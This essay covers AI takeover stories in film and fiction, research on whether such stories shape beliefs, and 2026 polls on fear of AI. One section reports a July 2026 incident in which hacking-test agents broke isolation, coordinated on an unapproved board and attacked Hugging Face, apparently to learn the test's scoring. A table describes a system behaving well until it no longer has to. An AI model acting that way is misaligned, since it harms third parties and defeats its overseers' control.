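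Disembodied AIs already appeared in Cold War fiction. In *The Closed World*, Edwards describes the AIs of *Colossus* and *2001* as "disembodied" and "panoptic", or all-seeing. The way the machines get control has changed more. Colossus threatens people with missiles, while Ava exploits one young man's loneliness and the Entity exploits everybody's trust in what they hear and read. Their builders have also changed. Governments commissioned Colossus, WOPR and Skynet, whereas companies sell Samantha and the doll, and Ava's inventor pays for her with the profits of a search engine.

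This handful of well-known films, chosen partly because they differ, can't show a trend in fiction as a whole. But the films do follow changes in how people used computers. In 1970 few people outside governments and large firms used one, so a film-maker who wanted a computer to threaten everybody had good reason to give it weapons. By 2013 much of the audience carried a computer around and entered things into it that they told nobody else.

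### Why the machine has to lose

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom suggested that if people judge which futures are realistic partly by films and novels, they will overestimate the likelihood of those that make good stories, because those feel familiar. He called this *good-story bias*. For example, humanity suddenly dying out, with no warning and nothing to replace it, may be much likelier than heroes defeating an army of robots, but hardly anyone makes films about it because they wouldn't be much fun to watch.

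Bostrom's discussion is brief, but films illustrate his point. A plot needs a villain that the audience can see. Skynet is a computer network, so the film gives it a humanoid robot played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, and the Entity has a human assassin called Gabriel who fights for it. People also need a chance of winning. HAL controls the whole ship except for one airlock that Bowman can open by hand. The film Colossus, which gives people no such opening, lost money. Finally, the villain needs a motive that the audience can easily understand, such as survival or revenge. A machine that ended humanity to improve its score on some obscure measure would be hard to dramatize.

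Bostrom's remedy for good-story bias was to assign less probability to exciting scenarios and more to dull ones. Someone who gives a robot war a 4% chance and a quiet loss of control a 1% chance, only because the war is easier to picture, should lower the first number and raise the second. He thought the total for all existential risks might rise as well, since people may dismiss the dull ones without considering them. In 2002 good-story bias was a reasonable suspicion that experiments had not established, and Bostrom described the evidence on how people misjudge risks as ambiguous. He didn't say how much to adjust.

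The idea can also be used to argue against worrying about AI. A sceptic could argue that people should discount the whole subject because a machine that outgrows its makers is a very good story, one that has been retold successfully for two hundred years. That objection is fair against anyone whose fear comes from films, but it doesn't affect the four steps of the existential-risk argument, which have to be judged on their own evidence. Being dull doesn't make a forecast true either, since most dull predictions about the end of the world are also wrong.

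The table sets the usual film against the argument.

| | The usual story | The existential-risk argument |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | The machine wants to survive, take revenge or rule | Almost any goal will do, if power would help to achieve it and the machine lacks scruples |
| Body | A robot, or software with robots or a human henchman | None required; software could act through networks, money and the people it persuades or pays |
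| Speed | A sudden attack, followed by a fight that people can keep up with | Disputed: perhaps days after an intelligence explosion, perhaps decades of gradual dependence |
| Warning | The machine kills someone or announces itself while there is still time to act | Perhaps none that people recognise, since a capable system could behave well until it no longer had to |
| Ending | The heroes destroy a chip, a core or a drive | Humanity dies out or loses control permanently |

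Few of the films match the left-hand column in every row. WOPR has no wish to survive or rule, and Colossus wins. The largest difference between the columns is in the last row. A writer can let the machine win, as Jones did, but a permanent human defeat leaves little room for sequels like the two Jones wrote. The right-hand column is also less definite than the left, because a screenwriter has to choose one version of a takeover, while people who accept the argument disagree about how it would happen.

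Writers in other countries have imagined intelligent machines differently, though no country has told only one kind of story. Osamu Tezuka's *Astro Boy*, a Japanese comic that began in 1952, has a famous friendly robot, a boy who protects people even though his maker rejected him. But many people in Tezuka's stories mistreat robots, and many robots fight back. In *Ghost in the Shell* (1995), a Japanese animated film, a program that a government agency made for spying becomes conscious, asks for political asylum and merges with the police officer who is hunting it. In *Golem XIV* (1981), by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, people and the machine never fight for control. The American military builds a supercomputer to plan its wars, but the machine loses interest in them. It lectures on evolution and the limits of the human mind instead, and eventually stops talking to people. Lem wrote most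 of the book as these lectures, so it didn't need a strong plot.

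## How stories change what people imagine and believe

When Bostrom suggested in 2002 that good stories make some futures seem more likely than they are, he had little evidence about films. Researchers have since questioned people in several countries about science fiction and AI. Stories clearly supply much of what people picture when asked about AI's future, but it is much less clear that they make people more afraid of it.

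### Four ways a story could work

In the 1970s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described *availability*, the habit of judging an event more likely when examples of it come easily to mind. Someone who has just seen a report of a plane crash may overestimate the danger of flying, because a crash is easier to picture than thousands of safe landings. No machine has ever taken over the world, but *The Terminator* gives people a fictional example to recall. If availability affects how people judge the risk of a takeover, those who can easily picture one should think it more probable, and reminding them of such a film should raise their estimate for a while.

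*Cultivation* is the theory that long exposure to a kind of media shifts a viewer's picture of the real world. George Gerbner developed it to explain the effects of television. Television programmes contained far more violence than most viewers' lives did, so he expected heavy viewers to think the world more violent than light viewers did. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that people who have watched science fiction for years will be more afraid of AI than people who rarely watch it, even if nobody has just reminded them of a film. But this follows only if most of the stories show AI as dangerous. Helpful robots such as R2-D2 in *Star Wars* might offset the effect of villains such as Skynet.

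*Narrative transportation* is absorption in a story, which makes people less critical of the beliefs the story implies. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which more absorbed viewers were more likely to adopt beliefs that fitted the story and to think well of its protagonist. One gripping film could therefore influence a viewer's beliefs more than twenty dull ones. The effect need not be fear, since a viewer absorbed in *Her* might come away fonder of machines.

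People may also use a film as *shared shorthand*. Someone who says "like *The Terminator*" may only be saving time. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, trace the idea to Hughes and Kitzinger, whose British focus groups used fiction more to illustrate points about new technologies than as a source of facts. If this is right, people will mention films they do not believe, and even films they have not seen. They will also find it harder to discuss futures that no well-known film has shown.

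All four mechanisms could affect the same person. But availability, cultivation and transportation predict that stories change beliefs, while the shorthand account predicts only that stories change what people can easily picture and discuss.

### Calling weapons "killer robots"

Campaigners who want to ban autonomous weapons, which can attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots". Supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using films to scare the public. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether such a tactic works in a 2018 experiment, which they described for the website Good Authority.

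Researchers asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans for their views on autonomous weapons, using the term "killer robots" with only some of them. They also asked everyone which films and series they had seen from a list of popular titles, several of which featured killer robots. Half the sample answered the film question before giving their views on the weapons, and half answered it afterwards. If a reminder of *The Terminator* is enough to turn people against such weapons, those who saw the list first should have been more opposed.

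They were not, at least not by a statistically significant amount, and the phrase "killer robots" made no significant difference either. This counts against a large effect of availability, but the study could have missed a small one. With two groups of 500, a gap of less than about six percentage points on a yes-or-no question would usually not be significant. Reading a list of titles is also a much weaker experience than watching a film, and people who already associate armed robots with the Terminator need no reminder.

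In Young and Carpenter's survey, people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Their general opposition could have many causes, since the researchers had no control over who became a fan. Among the most dedicated fans, opposition was stronger when the question about films came first. This is better evidence that fiction can affect an opinion, because Young and Carpenter decided who would see that question first. However, the effect of question order appeared only in this small subgroup, which makes it more likely to be a fluke than if it had appeared in the whole sample.

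When respondents explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or tactical reasons for not letting machines decide whom to kill. Young and Carpenter concluded that the weapons themselves explained more of the public's opposition than films did. People do not always know what has influenced them, but the experiment also supports this conclusion.

### What frequent viewers think

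Cultivation is slow, so following the same people over time tests it better than a single survey does. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. It measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, using questions about developing, publicly funding and banning it.

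They also asked people what first came to mind when they thought about AI. Nearly half gave a general answer such as "robots" or "computers". About 13% described dangers, but only 56 people, or 3% of the sample, mentioned a takeover or the end of the world. Another 11% named science fiction. Thirty-five people thought of the Terminator or Skynet, and 45 thought of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant.

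Science fiction viewing had no significant overall relationship with support for AI in March, or with how that support changed by the autumn. If science fiction cultivated fear of AI, frequent viewers should have supported AI less. They were more likely to name a film when asked about AI, but no more likely to describe AI as dangerous.

The same answers fit poorly with the availability explanation. People who thought first of dangers supported AI less, by about a quarter of a point, other things being equal, but those who thought first of a film did not differ significantly from everyone else in their support. Some of them had friendly machines in mind, such as the android Data in *Star Trek*, which may have diluted any effect of the frightening ones.

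Science fiction seemed to matter more for people who also followed technology news. Among those who followed it regularly, the statistical model predicted autumn support of 2.89 for science-fiction fans and 2.30 for people who did not watch science fiction. Among people who did not follow the news, there was almost no gap. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which was mostly favourable to AI at the time, made science fiction's friendly machines more believable and its menacing ones less so.

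The pattern was reversed for conversation. Fans who regularly talked about technology had predicted support of 1.77, compared with 2.65 for fans who never did. Perhaps frightening films give people more to talk about. That would fit the idea that fiction serves as a shorthand, and that a film affects opinion mainly when people use it in discussion. But these patterns, together with a similar one for news and conversation, explained less than 1% of the variation in people's answers.

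Frequent viewers of science fiction can be more enthusiastic even about a technology that fiction portrays as horrible. In the *Black Mirror* episode "White Christmas", a man imprisons uploaded human minds as virtual servants. Yet in a February 2024 survey of 1,015 American adults, people who watched more science fiction were more in favour of developing mind-uploading technology. Each additional point on a four-point viewing scale was associated with about 0.3 points more support on a five-point scale, after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other background differences.

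One explanation is that even a grim story makes a technology look possible and exciting. The horror film *The Lawnmower Man* (1992) created enthusiasm for virtual reality. But although frequent viewers in the 2024 survey were more in favour of mind uploading than others, they were not significantly more likely to think that people would develop it.

The survey also tested transportation by asking viewers how mentally and emotionally immersed they felt while watching science fiction. The more absorbed viewers thought it more likely that people would learn to upload minds and to make other planets habitable. They were also more in favour of making other planets habitable, but not of uploading minds. This partly supports transportation, but the measure was rough. The questions were about science fiction in general, not a particular story, and the researchers gave everyone who rarely watched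 it a score of zero. The survey did not ask about machines taking over.

### Finding the films realistic

In the spring of 2020, Nader and colleagues asked 1,222 people in the United States what AI can do. From a list of answers, 228 people (19%) chose "take over the world", and 51% chose "replace human jobs".

People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think AI could take over the world. This is evidence against a simple effect of films, but it is not strong, because most people had more than one source of information, and someone who reads about AI only in newspapers may still have seen *The Terminator*.

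Nader and colleagues then compared people who thought entertainment portrayed AI realistically with people who thought it did not. The groups differed most clearly on whether they could have an affectionate relationship with an AI. Excluding neutral answers, 42% of those who found the portrayals realistic thought they could, compared with 15% of those who found them unrealistic. The first group was also more optimistic about AI's future.

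For a takeover, the figures were 24% and 19%. Nader and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, but a standard test of the counts they give does not support that. The test gives a p-value of about 0.19, which means that a gap at least this large would occur about one time in five even if the groups did not really differ. The survey therefore offers little evidence that people who believe the films are more likely to fear a takeover.

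People who already think they could love a machine may find *Her* realistic for that reason, so even the large difference over affection does not show that films changed anybody's mind. Respondents also did not accept everything they saw on screen. Of those who rated *Her*, 54% called its portrayal of AI realistic, compared with 35% for the *Terminator* films.

Before the survey, the researchers held discussions with students and staff at the University of Texas at Austin and showed them clips from *Terminator 2*. The clips gave one participant something to disagree with. This person thought an AI catastrophe was realistic but expected it to look nothing like the films. An AI that was brilliant in one way and stupid in another might "accidentally turn the world into ash" while trying to optimise some product. This scenario is much closer to Wiener's bottle factory than to Skynet.

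### What people say has influenced them

A more direct approach is to ask people whether stories have influenced them. For *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 510 people in each of France, India, Japan and the United States in December 2022 and January 2023. They adapted four of Cave and Dihal's hopes and fears to war, using stories about smarter weapons produced by AI, a malevolent superintelligence that overthrows its creators, AI companions, and whether machines could learn to be human.

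In all four countries, people were most familiar with the story about smarter weapons and most often said it had influenced their thinking. The uprising story ranked second for influence in every country except Japan. A third of Japanese respondents said none of the stories had influenced them, compared with 9% of Indian respondents.

Fifty-seven percent of Indian respondents, 51% of Americans and 39% of French respondents said popular culture had influenced their views on regulating such weapons, while 51% of Japanese respondents were unsure. The share who answered "I don't know" when asked to explain ranged from 42% in the United States to 76% in Japan, and few of the others connected a particular story with a reason for regulation. One French respondent did, saying the Swedish television series *Real Humans* had shown why laws were necessary.

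When respondents answered in their own words, they also gave the uprising less prominence than the films do. Many, especially Americans, worried that bad people would use AI weapons or that the weapons would malfunction. Bode and colleagues suggest that the image of the Terminator may be less influential than many people assume. Some respondents drew on stories from outside Hollywood. More than a quarter of those in India named works of popular culture, mostly Indian films such as *Robot* (2010), though these contain uprisings too.

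Such answers show which stories people recognise and which they think have affected them. They are poor evidence of actual influence, because people may not notice a film's effect on them, or may assume it had one just because they remember it.

### The imagination gap

Vicsek and Pinter, of Corvinus University of Budapest, distinguished what people could imagine from what they expected. They interviewed 60 undergraduates aged 19 to 23, none of whom studied a STEM subject or worked in computing. They interviewed 30 of them between October 2021 and April 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the other 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction.

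Each student described a very bad and a very good long-term future involving AI and robots, without considering how likely either was. In another part of the interview, students said what they thought would probably happen. The interviewers also asked directly about science fiction, so Vicsek and Pinter could compare what students said about its influence with how often students had mentioned it unprompted.

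The students found it easy to imagine bad futures. One described everything in flames and people fighting robots, followed by a robot dictatorship. He thought he had got this from a film but could not say which one. Others mentioned the idle passengers of *WALL-E*, or *Black Mirror*. Asked for a very negative future, one student answered, "Like the Matrix!" About a third of the students used a title like this in place of a description, expecting the interviewer to fill in the rest.

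Students described good futures in less detail, and most of these resembled the present with better appliances rather than the transformed societies of the bad futures. They hoped that AI would cure diseases or do dangerous jobs, but seldom said what life would be like afterwards. By far the most common theme was ease, with robots doing the washing-up and voice commands running the house. One student started from robot vacuum cleaners and imagined everything else working as automatically. Only a few mentioned a hopeful film, and some borrowed the pleasant opening scenes of films in which things later go wrong.

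Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the *AI futures imagination gap*. More than half the students said the negative future was easier to talk about. Some said the positive one was easier, but their reasons suggested wishful thinking. One explained that he thought it was more likely and wanted it to happen.

Students could be familiar with takeover stories without having watched them. Fifty of the 60 mentioned science fiction unprompted. Eight said it had not influenced them, though seven of them had brought it up without prompting. One student who disliked the genre had picked up the idea of a takeover from other people and internet jokes. Another said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

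Most of the students still did not expect the films to come true. Only two considered science fiction highly realistic, and six considered it entirely unrealistic. The rest thought it exaggerated real problems. They thought its worst futures were unlikely and typically placed them 100 to 200 years away. A few students became more positive about AI because they found the films so negative.

These interviews fit the shorthand account well. The students mentioned films they did not believe and films they had not seen, and they struggled when they had no film to borrow from. The interviews fit the availability account less well, because the future that came most easily to mind was usually not the one the students expected. One student said she first thought of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner*, but on reflection did not think things would turn out like that. Films might still have raised her estimate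 of the likelihood of such a future from almost nothing to something small. The interviews could not show this, since nobody knows what she would have thought without the films.

In the later interviews, ChatGPT and similar programs had partly replaced films as a source of students' ideas about AI. In 2021 and 2022, many students had used nothing more advanced than Apple's Siri, which they did not regard as real AI. By 2024 and 2025, many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. Some thought using AI had exposed the films' exaggerations, while others found the films more plausible now that a machine could hold a fluent conversation.

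This change is not surprising, but 30 students in each period is too few to measure it precisely. The sample was also young, educated and from one city, and Vicsek and Pinter do not claim that it represents Hungary.

The more serious doubt is whether the gap arises because dystopian stories circulate so widely. Vicsek and Pinter include this cause in their definition, but the interviews support the existence of the gap much better than they support this explanation. Disaster may be easier to describe than happiness, with or without films. One student said that a future in which everyone is satisfied offers less potential for drama, which would explain both why he found it hard to describe and why studios rarely film it. Asking the same students to imagine good and bad futures for medicine or farming would have helped show how much of the gap is specific to AI.

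Vicsek and Pinter want more detailed positive visions, so that people can argue about which future they would like as well as which they fear. They recommend *backcasting*, in which a group agrees on a desirable future and works backwards to the steps that would lead there. They also mention contests for stories set in a plausible and positive 2045, run by the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology. If a shortage of good examples causes the gap, people should find a good future easier to describe after reading such stories, which a fairly cheap experiment could test.

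### What it would take to show that films cause fear

Most of this research compares people who chose their own viewing. Suppose science fiction has no effect on support for AI, and 80% of technology enthusiasts and 40% of everyone else support it. If three-quarters of frequent viewers but only a quarter of infrequent viewers are enthusiasts, 70% of frequent viewers and 50% of infrequent viewers will support AI. Science fiction would then appear to raise support by 20 points, even though the difference comes from who chose to watch it.

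The same problem can hide a real effect. Science fiction might frighten its viewers but attract people who were already unusually keen on technology, and the two effects could cancel out. So the lack of an overall relationship in Brewer and colleagues' survey does not prove that films are harmless. Researchers can adjust for age, education and other things they have measured, but not for everything that leads someone to watch *The Terminator*. Questioning the same people twice helps to establish whether the viewing or the opinion came first, but something else, such as an interest in computers, could still have affected both their viewing and the change in their opinions. National polls measure how common the fear is, but not where it came from.

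In experiments, researchers can avoid the problem by choosing what each person sees. Brewer and colleagues describe one from 2021 that combined pictures with short texts about AI. Support was lowest among people who saw menacing machines, such as Skynet, with a text about AI's dangers, and highest among people who saw friendly robots with a text about its benefits. This is good evidence that pictures and words can reinforce each other, at least briefly, but watching a two-hour film may affect people differently from seeing a picture.

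A better experiment would randomly assign people to watch *The Terminator*, an equally tense thriller with a human villain, or a film about a friendly robot. The ordinary thriller is necessary because any frightening film might make people more anxious in general. Random assignment would make the groups similar on average, including in their enthusiasm for technology, so the films would have caused any reliable difference between them afterwards. Participants would then describe a good and a bad future with AI, and separately estimate the chance that AI will permanently take control from humanity. The researchers would repeat the questions a month later, and would not reveal beforehand that the film and the questions were connected.

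The results could also help separate the mechanisms. If availability explains the effect, estimates should rise soon after people watch *The Terminator* and fall as the film becomes less fresh in their minds. If transportation explains it, the rise should be largest among people who were absorbed in the film, and interrupting the film for some viewers should reduce the effect. If people use the film only as shorthand, it should appear in their descriptions of the future while their estimates stay the same.

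Such an experiment would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25% in the share of people who expect a takeover. Cultivation would be even harder to test, because researchers would have to control what people watched for months or years. Even then, they would struggle to find adults who did not already know about the Terminator.

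## What surveys show the public fears

National polls show how common fear of AI is and how it compares with other worries, though they can't establish its source. In late 2026, about a third of American adults chose one of the most alarmed answers when asked about AI wiping out humanity. Roughly twice as many saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs.

The fear used to be less prominent. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, covers what the New York Times published about AI from 1986 to 2016. The coverage was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, though worries about losing control of AI grew in the later years. Newspaper articles are only a rough guide to what readers think, and a British survey published by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal in 2019 found a gloomier public. Of the eight hopes and fears described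 to respondents, only the hope of an easier life excited more people than it worried. A quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots.

### The break-in and the warnings

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, published in August by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR thought the agents had attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. That makes them more like Wiener's war machine, which learns from a score, than like Skynet.

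The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

SmarterArticles' blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes how Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. President Trump dismissed the warnings and later called them a "hoax".

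### The polls

Pollsters soon began asking the public about AI risk. Politico's poll, described in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), began five days after Coxon resigned. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) came out on 18 September, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, ended two days later. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on 30 September.

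The table also includes three more polls, one each from Britain, the United States and Russia. Opinium conducted the September poll in Britain for LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. The American poll from October comes from The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, and the Russian one from November comes from Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026).

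| Poll | Date (2026) | Sample | Question, in short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 US adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate (63% in all) |
| | | | Pause development or continue? | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| CBS/YouGov | Published 18 September | US adults | Will AI act on its own to harm people? | Most worry that it will, but Americans want to slow development, not stop it |
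| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September | 1,277 US adults | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | US adults | How concerned are you that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat (73% in all) |
| | | | Which worries you more, people misusing AI or autonomous agents? | 52% misuse, 33% agents |
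| Opinium/LBC | September | UK adults | What should happen to development of the most powerful AI? | 37% pause it until safeguards are stronger, 18% stop it altogether |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 US adults | How great is the risk that the growth of AI will lead to human extinction? | 33% high |
| Russian Field/Naked Science | 3–6 November | 1,800 Russian adults | Are fears that AI will escape human control justified or exaggerated? | 59% justified, 31% exaggerated |

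### Why the figures differ

American fear of extinction was 73% in one poll and 33% in another two weeks later, but most of that gap comes from the wording. The 73% in Quinnipiac's poll includes everyone who was at least "somewhat" concerned, while the 33% in October covers only people who saw a high risk. The more alarmed answers are much closer together. In Politico's poll, 37% called the destruction of humanity a significant risk or almost certain, and 38% told Quinnipiac they were very concerned.

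*Risk* and *concern* are also different. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could reasonably be very concerned, since everyone would die, while someone who thinks it fairly likely might hardly ever worry. Agreeing with Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially threaten" also commits people to very little, because AI could threaten human survival without ending it. Journalists often blur the difference between risk and concern. Common Dreams ran the headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), but Politico had asked about risk, and two-fifths of that 63% had called the risk only moderate.

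The share of people who don't answer also affects the results. Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество* gives the rest of Politico's results: 15% thought the risk very small, 7% thought there was none, and 15% could not say. In Quinnipiac's poll, only about 2% gave no answer. Leaving out the undecided raises Politico's figure from 63% to 74%, almost exactly the same as Quinnipiac's. The questions are different enough that the close match is partly luck, but it shows how much an apparent disagreement between polls can depend on the share of undecided people.

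Poll results on slowing AI development vary for a similar reason. Politico offered a choice between pausing and continuing, and 48% chose the pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while another 47% wanted them to slow down. Politico's poll had no option for people who wanted slower progress without a pause.

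There is a larger difference between how many people agree that AI is a threat when asked and how many think of the threat unprompted. When Brewer and colleagues asked Americans in 2020 what first came to mind about AI, only 3% mentioned a takeover or the end of the world. For many years YouGov (2023), a polling company, has asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. In 2016 only 5% chose robots or AI. The share rose by ten points in 2023, after ChatGPT's release and a public statement in which senior researchers compared the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Yet when YouGov asked Britons about AI by itself in December 2025, 75% were concerned that it could eventually threaten humanity.

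Some of these people may worry about every threat they are asked about. In an earlier American poll by YouGov, one person in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine possible causes of extinction on the list. In the same poll, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons and a quarter for an alien invasion. The result for aliens is a reason to doubt that the 44% is a considered forecast.

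### What people fear more than extinction

Extinction came last of the five AI risks that The Pulse of NH lists from the October poll, with 33% seeing a high risk of it. More people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%), leaving people unable to make their own decisions without it (62%), and increasing inequality (54%). This ranking shows which harms people expect most, not how much each one matters. Someone could think lost jobs far more likely than extinction and still want the government to work on extinction first.

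The 62% who feared losing the ability to decide for themselves deserve more attention than they usually get. The existential-risk argument covers permanent loss of control as well as extinction, and people seem to find loss of control more likely. SmarterArticles reports that in an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 Americans for Yahoo News, 53% thought AI at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, while 63% thought it at least somewhat likely to become too advanced for humans to control. Depending on AI for everyday decisions is different from losing control of it, and is closer to what happens in "The Machine Stops" than to anything in *The Terminator*.

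Even after the break-in, more Americans told Quinnipiac that they worried about what people would do with AI than about what AI agents would do by themselves. This is evidence against the idea that people are mainly afraid of rebellious robots. Some may doubt that AI can act by itself. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October 2025, 41.5% of 2,519 American adults at least somewhat agreed that systems such as ChatGPT "can only do what humans tell them to do". Wiener had complained about a very similar belief in 1960. To anybody who holds it, misuse is the obvious danger. Still, a third of Americans worried more about autonomous agents, which is a large share for a danger that few people had encountered outside fiction before July.

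People also expect AI to harm others more than themselves. In the same survey by Eom and colleagues, 48.6% thought AI would be mostly or very risky for society, but only 24.1% thought so for themselves. Perhaps many respondents who called AI risky for society were thinking of milder harms that they might escape, such as job losses or political manipulation, rather than extinction, which nobody would escape.

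Chapman University's annual survey of American fears ranks fears about AI among other fears. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI harming the political process came third, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and that AI hurting the economy came seventh. AI replacing people at work ranked lower, a little behind climate change. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports that, of 1,221 adults surveyed in April 2026, 51.9% were afraid or very afraid of AI harming politics and 49.7% of AI hurting the economy.

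Gazzetta explains that Chapman had only just added questions specifically about AI, so the survey cannot show that fears about AI had grown, although the presenters on Marketplace discussed the results as AI climbing the ranks. The results came out in October, but the interviews took place three months before the break-in.

British surveys show a similar order of concerns. In June 2026, adults surveyed by the Office for National Statistics most often complained that AI made it hard to tell whether information was fake (81%), followed by its use of personal data without consent (77%) (ONS, 2026). They most often named the cost of living, the health service and the economy as important issues facing the country. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that seven in ten people in Britain worried about AI's economic effects, and that half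 expected them to be worse than an ordinary recession.

### Who is afraid

In the ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 65% of Americans under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. In the Russian poll, older people were more likely to think fears of losing control of AI were justified (68% of those over 60, compared with 49% of those under 30). The questions differ, and worries about jobs may explain much of the American result, but the Russian poll is a reason not to assume that young people everywhere are the most frightened.

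Nervousness about AI also varies between countries. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) found that AI products made 62% of Britons nervous, against an average of 50% across 32 countries, and placed Britain among a group of anxious English-speaking countries. This pattern is weak evidence that Hollywood's English-language films cause the anxiety, because people all over the world watch them and English-speaking countries have many other things in common, including much of their news.

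People who use AI are not consistently more or less afraid of it than people who don't. In the earlier YouGov poll that asked about aliens, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In Chapman's survey, 46% of weekly users feared that AI would harm politics, compared with 55% of people who never used it. The two surveys asked about different fears, and the users had probably changed too, since the first people to try a new technology tend to read a lot about it.

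### What the timing can show

In the autumn of 2025, 53% of Americans already thought AI likely to destroy humanity, so the 2026 break-in and September warnings did not create the fear of extinction. Experts had been giving warnings for years by then, including the 2023 statement, and those earlier warnings could have helped create it.

It is harder to tell whether those events made people more afraid. Our World in Data notes that comparable opinion data on AI over long periods is rare, and most of the September questions were new. Answers to two of the questions that pollsters had asked before suggest that general attitudes hardly changed. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. With samples of this size, a three-point rise could easily be chance. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily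 lives, little different from the figure in March, before the break-in. Neither question was about extinction, so people could have become more worried about what future AI will do without changing their answers.

YouGov has asked directly about extinction for longer. In April 2023, 46% of more than 20,000 Americans chose one of the two most concerned answers about AI ending the human race (YouGov, 2023). The figure was 43% in a smaller survey that November (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36% in a late 2024 survey with almost identical wording.

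This decline is hard to explain if films determine how frightened people are. Americans still knew *The Terminator* in 2024, and the first *Mission: Impossible* film about the Entity came out between 2023 and 2024. Familiar stories might keep fear high from year to year, but something else must explain why it rises and falls.

Politics is one possible explanation. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that by 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. Films and news of the break-in reached both groups, so neither alone explains why only the liberals' figure rose. Liberals may have been reacting to Trump's support for fast development or to technology companies' closeness to him, and conservatives may have found his dismissal of the danger reassuring. The polls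 do not test these explanations.

The gap between the parties depends on the question. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Harris voters told Politico's pollsters that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The two groups differed mainly on the next answer, a "significant" risk, which 17% of Trump voters and 26% of Harris voters chose. A month later, 24% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction.

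People noticed the warnings. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. About half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed their own warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. In Britain, almost one in four people told Opinium that they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings, though most of these had only cut down. That is better evidence of an effect than a statement of concern, because it describes behaviour. But people were reporting both their behaviour and the reason for it, and someone who had lost interest in a chatbot might prefer to give a more serious reason for using it less.

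Before the break-in, a pollster called Kobe Yank-Jacobs discussed with colleagues at The Argument, an American magazine, what might make voters care more about AI. He worried that the answer was "a crisis". Something like a crisis came that summer, but the polls can't separate its effect from that of the warnings, because everyone interviewed in mid-September could have heard about both. There was also a midterm election campaign and growing local opposition to data centres, which 66% of Americans opposed building by October.

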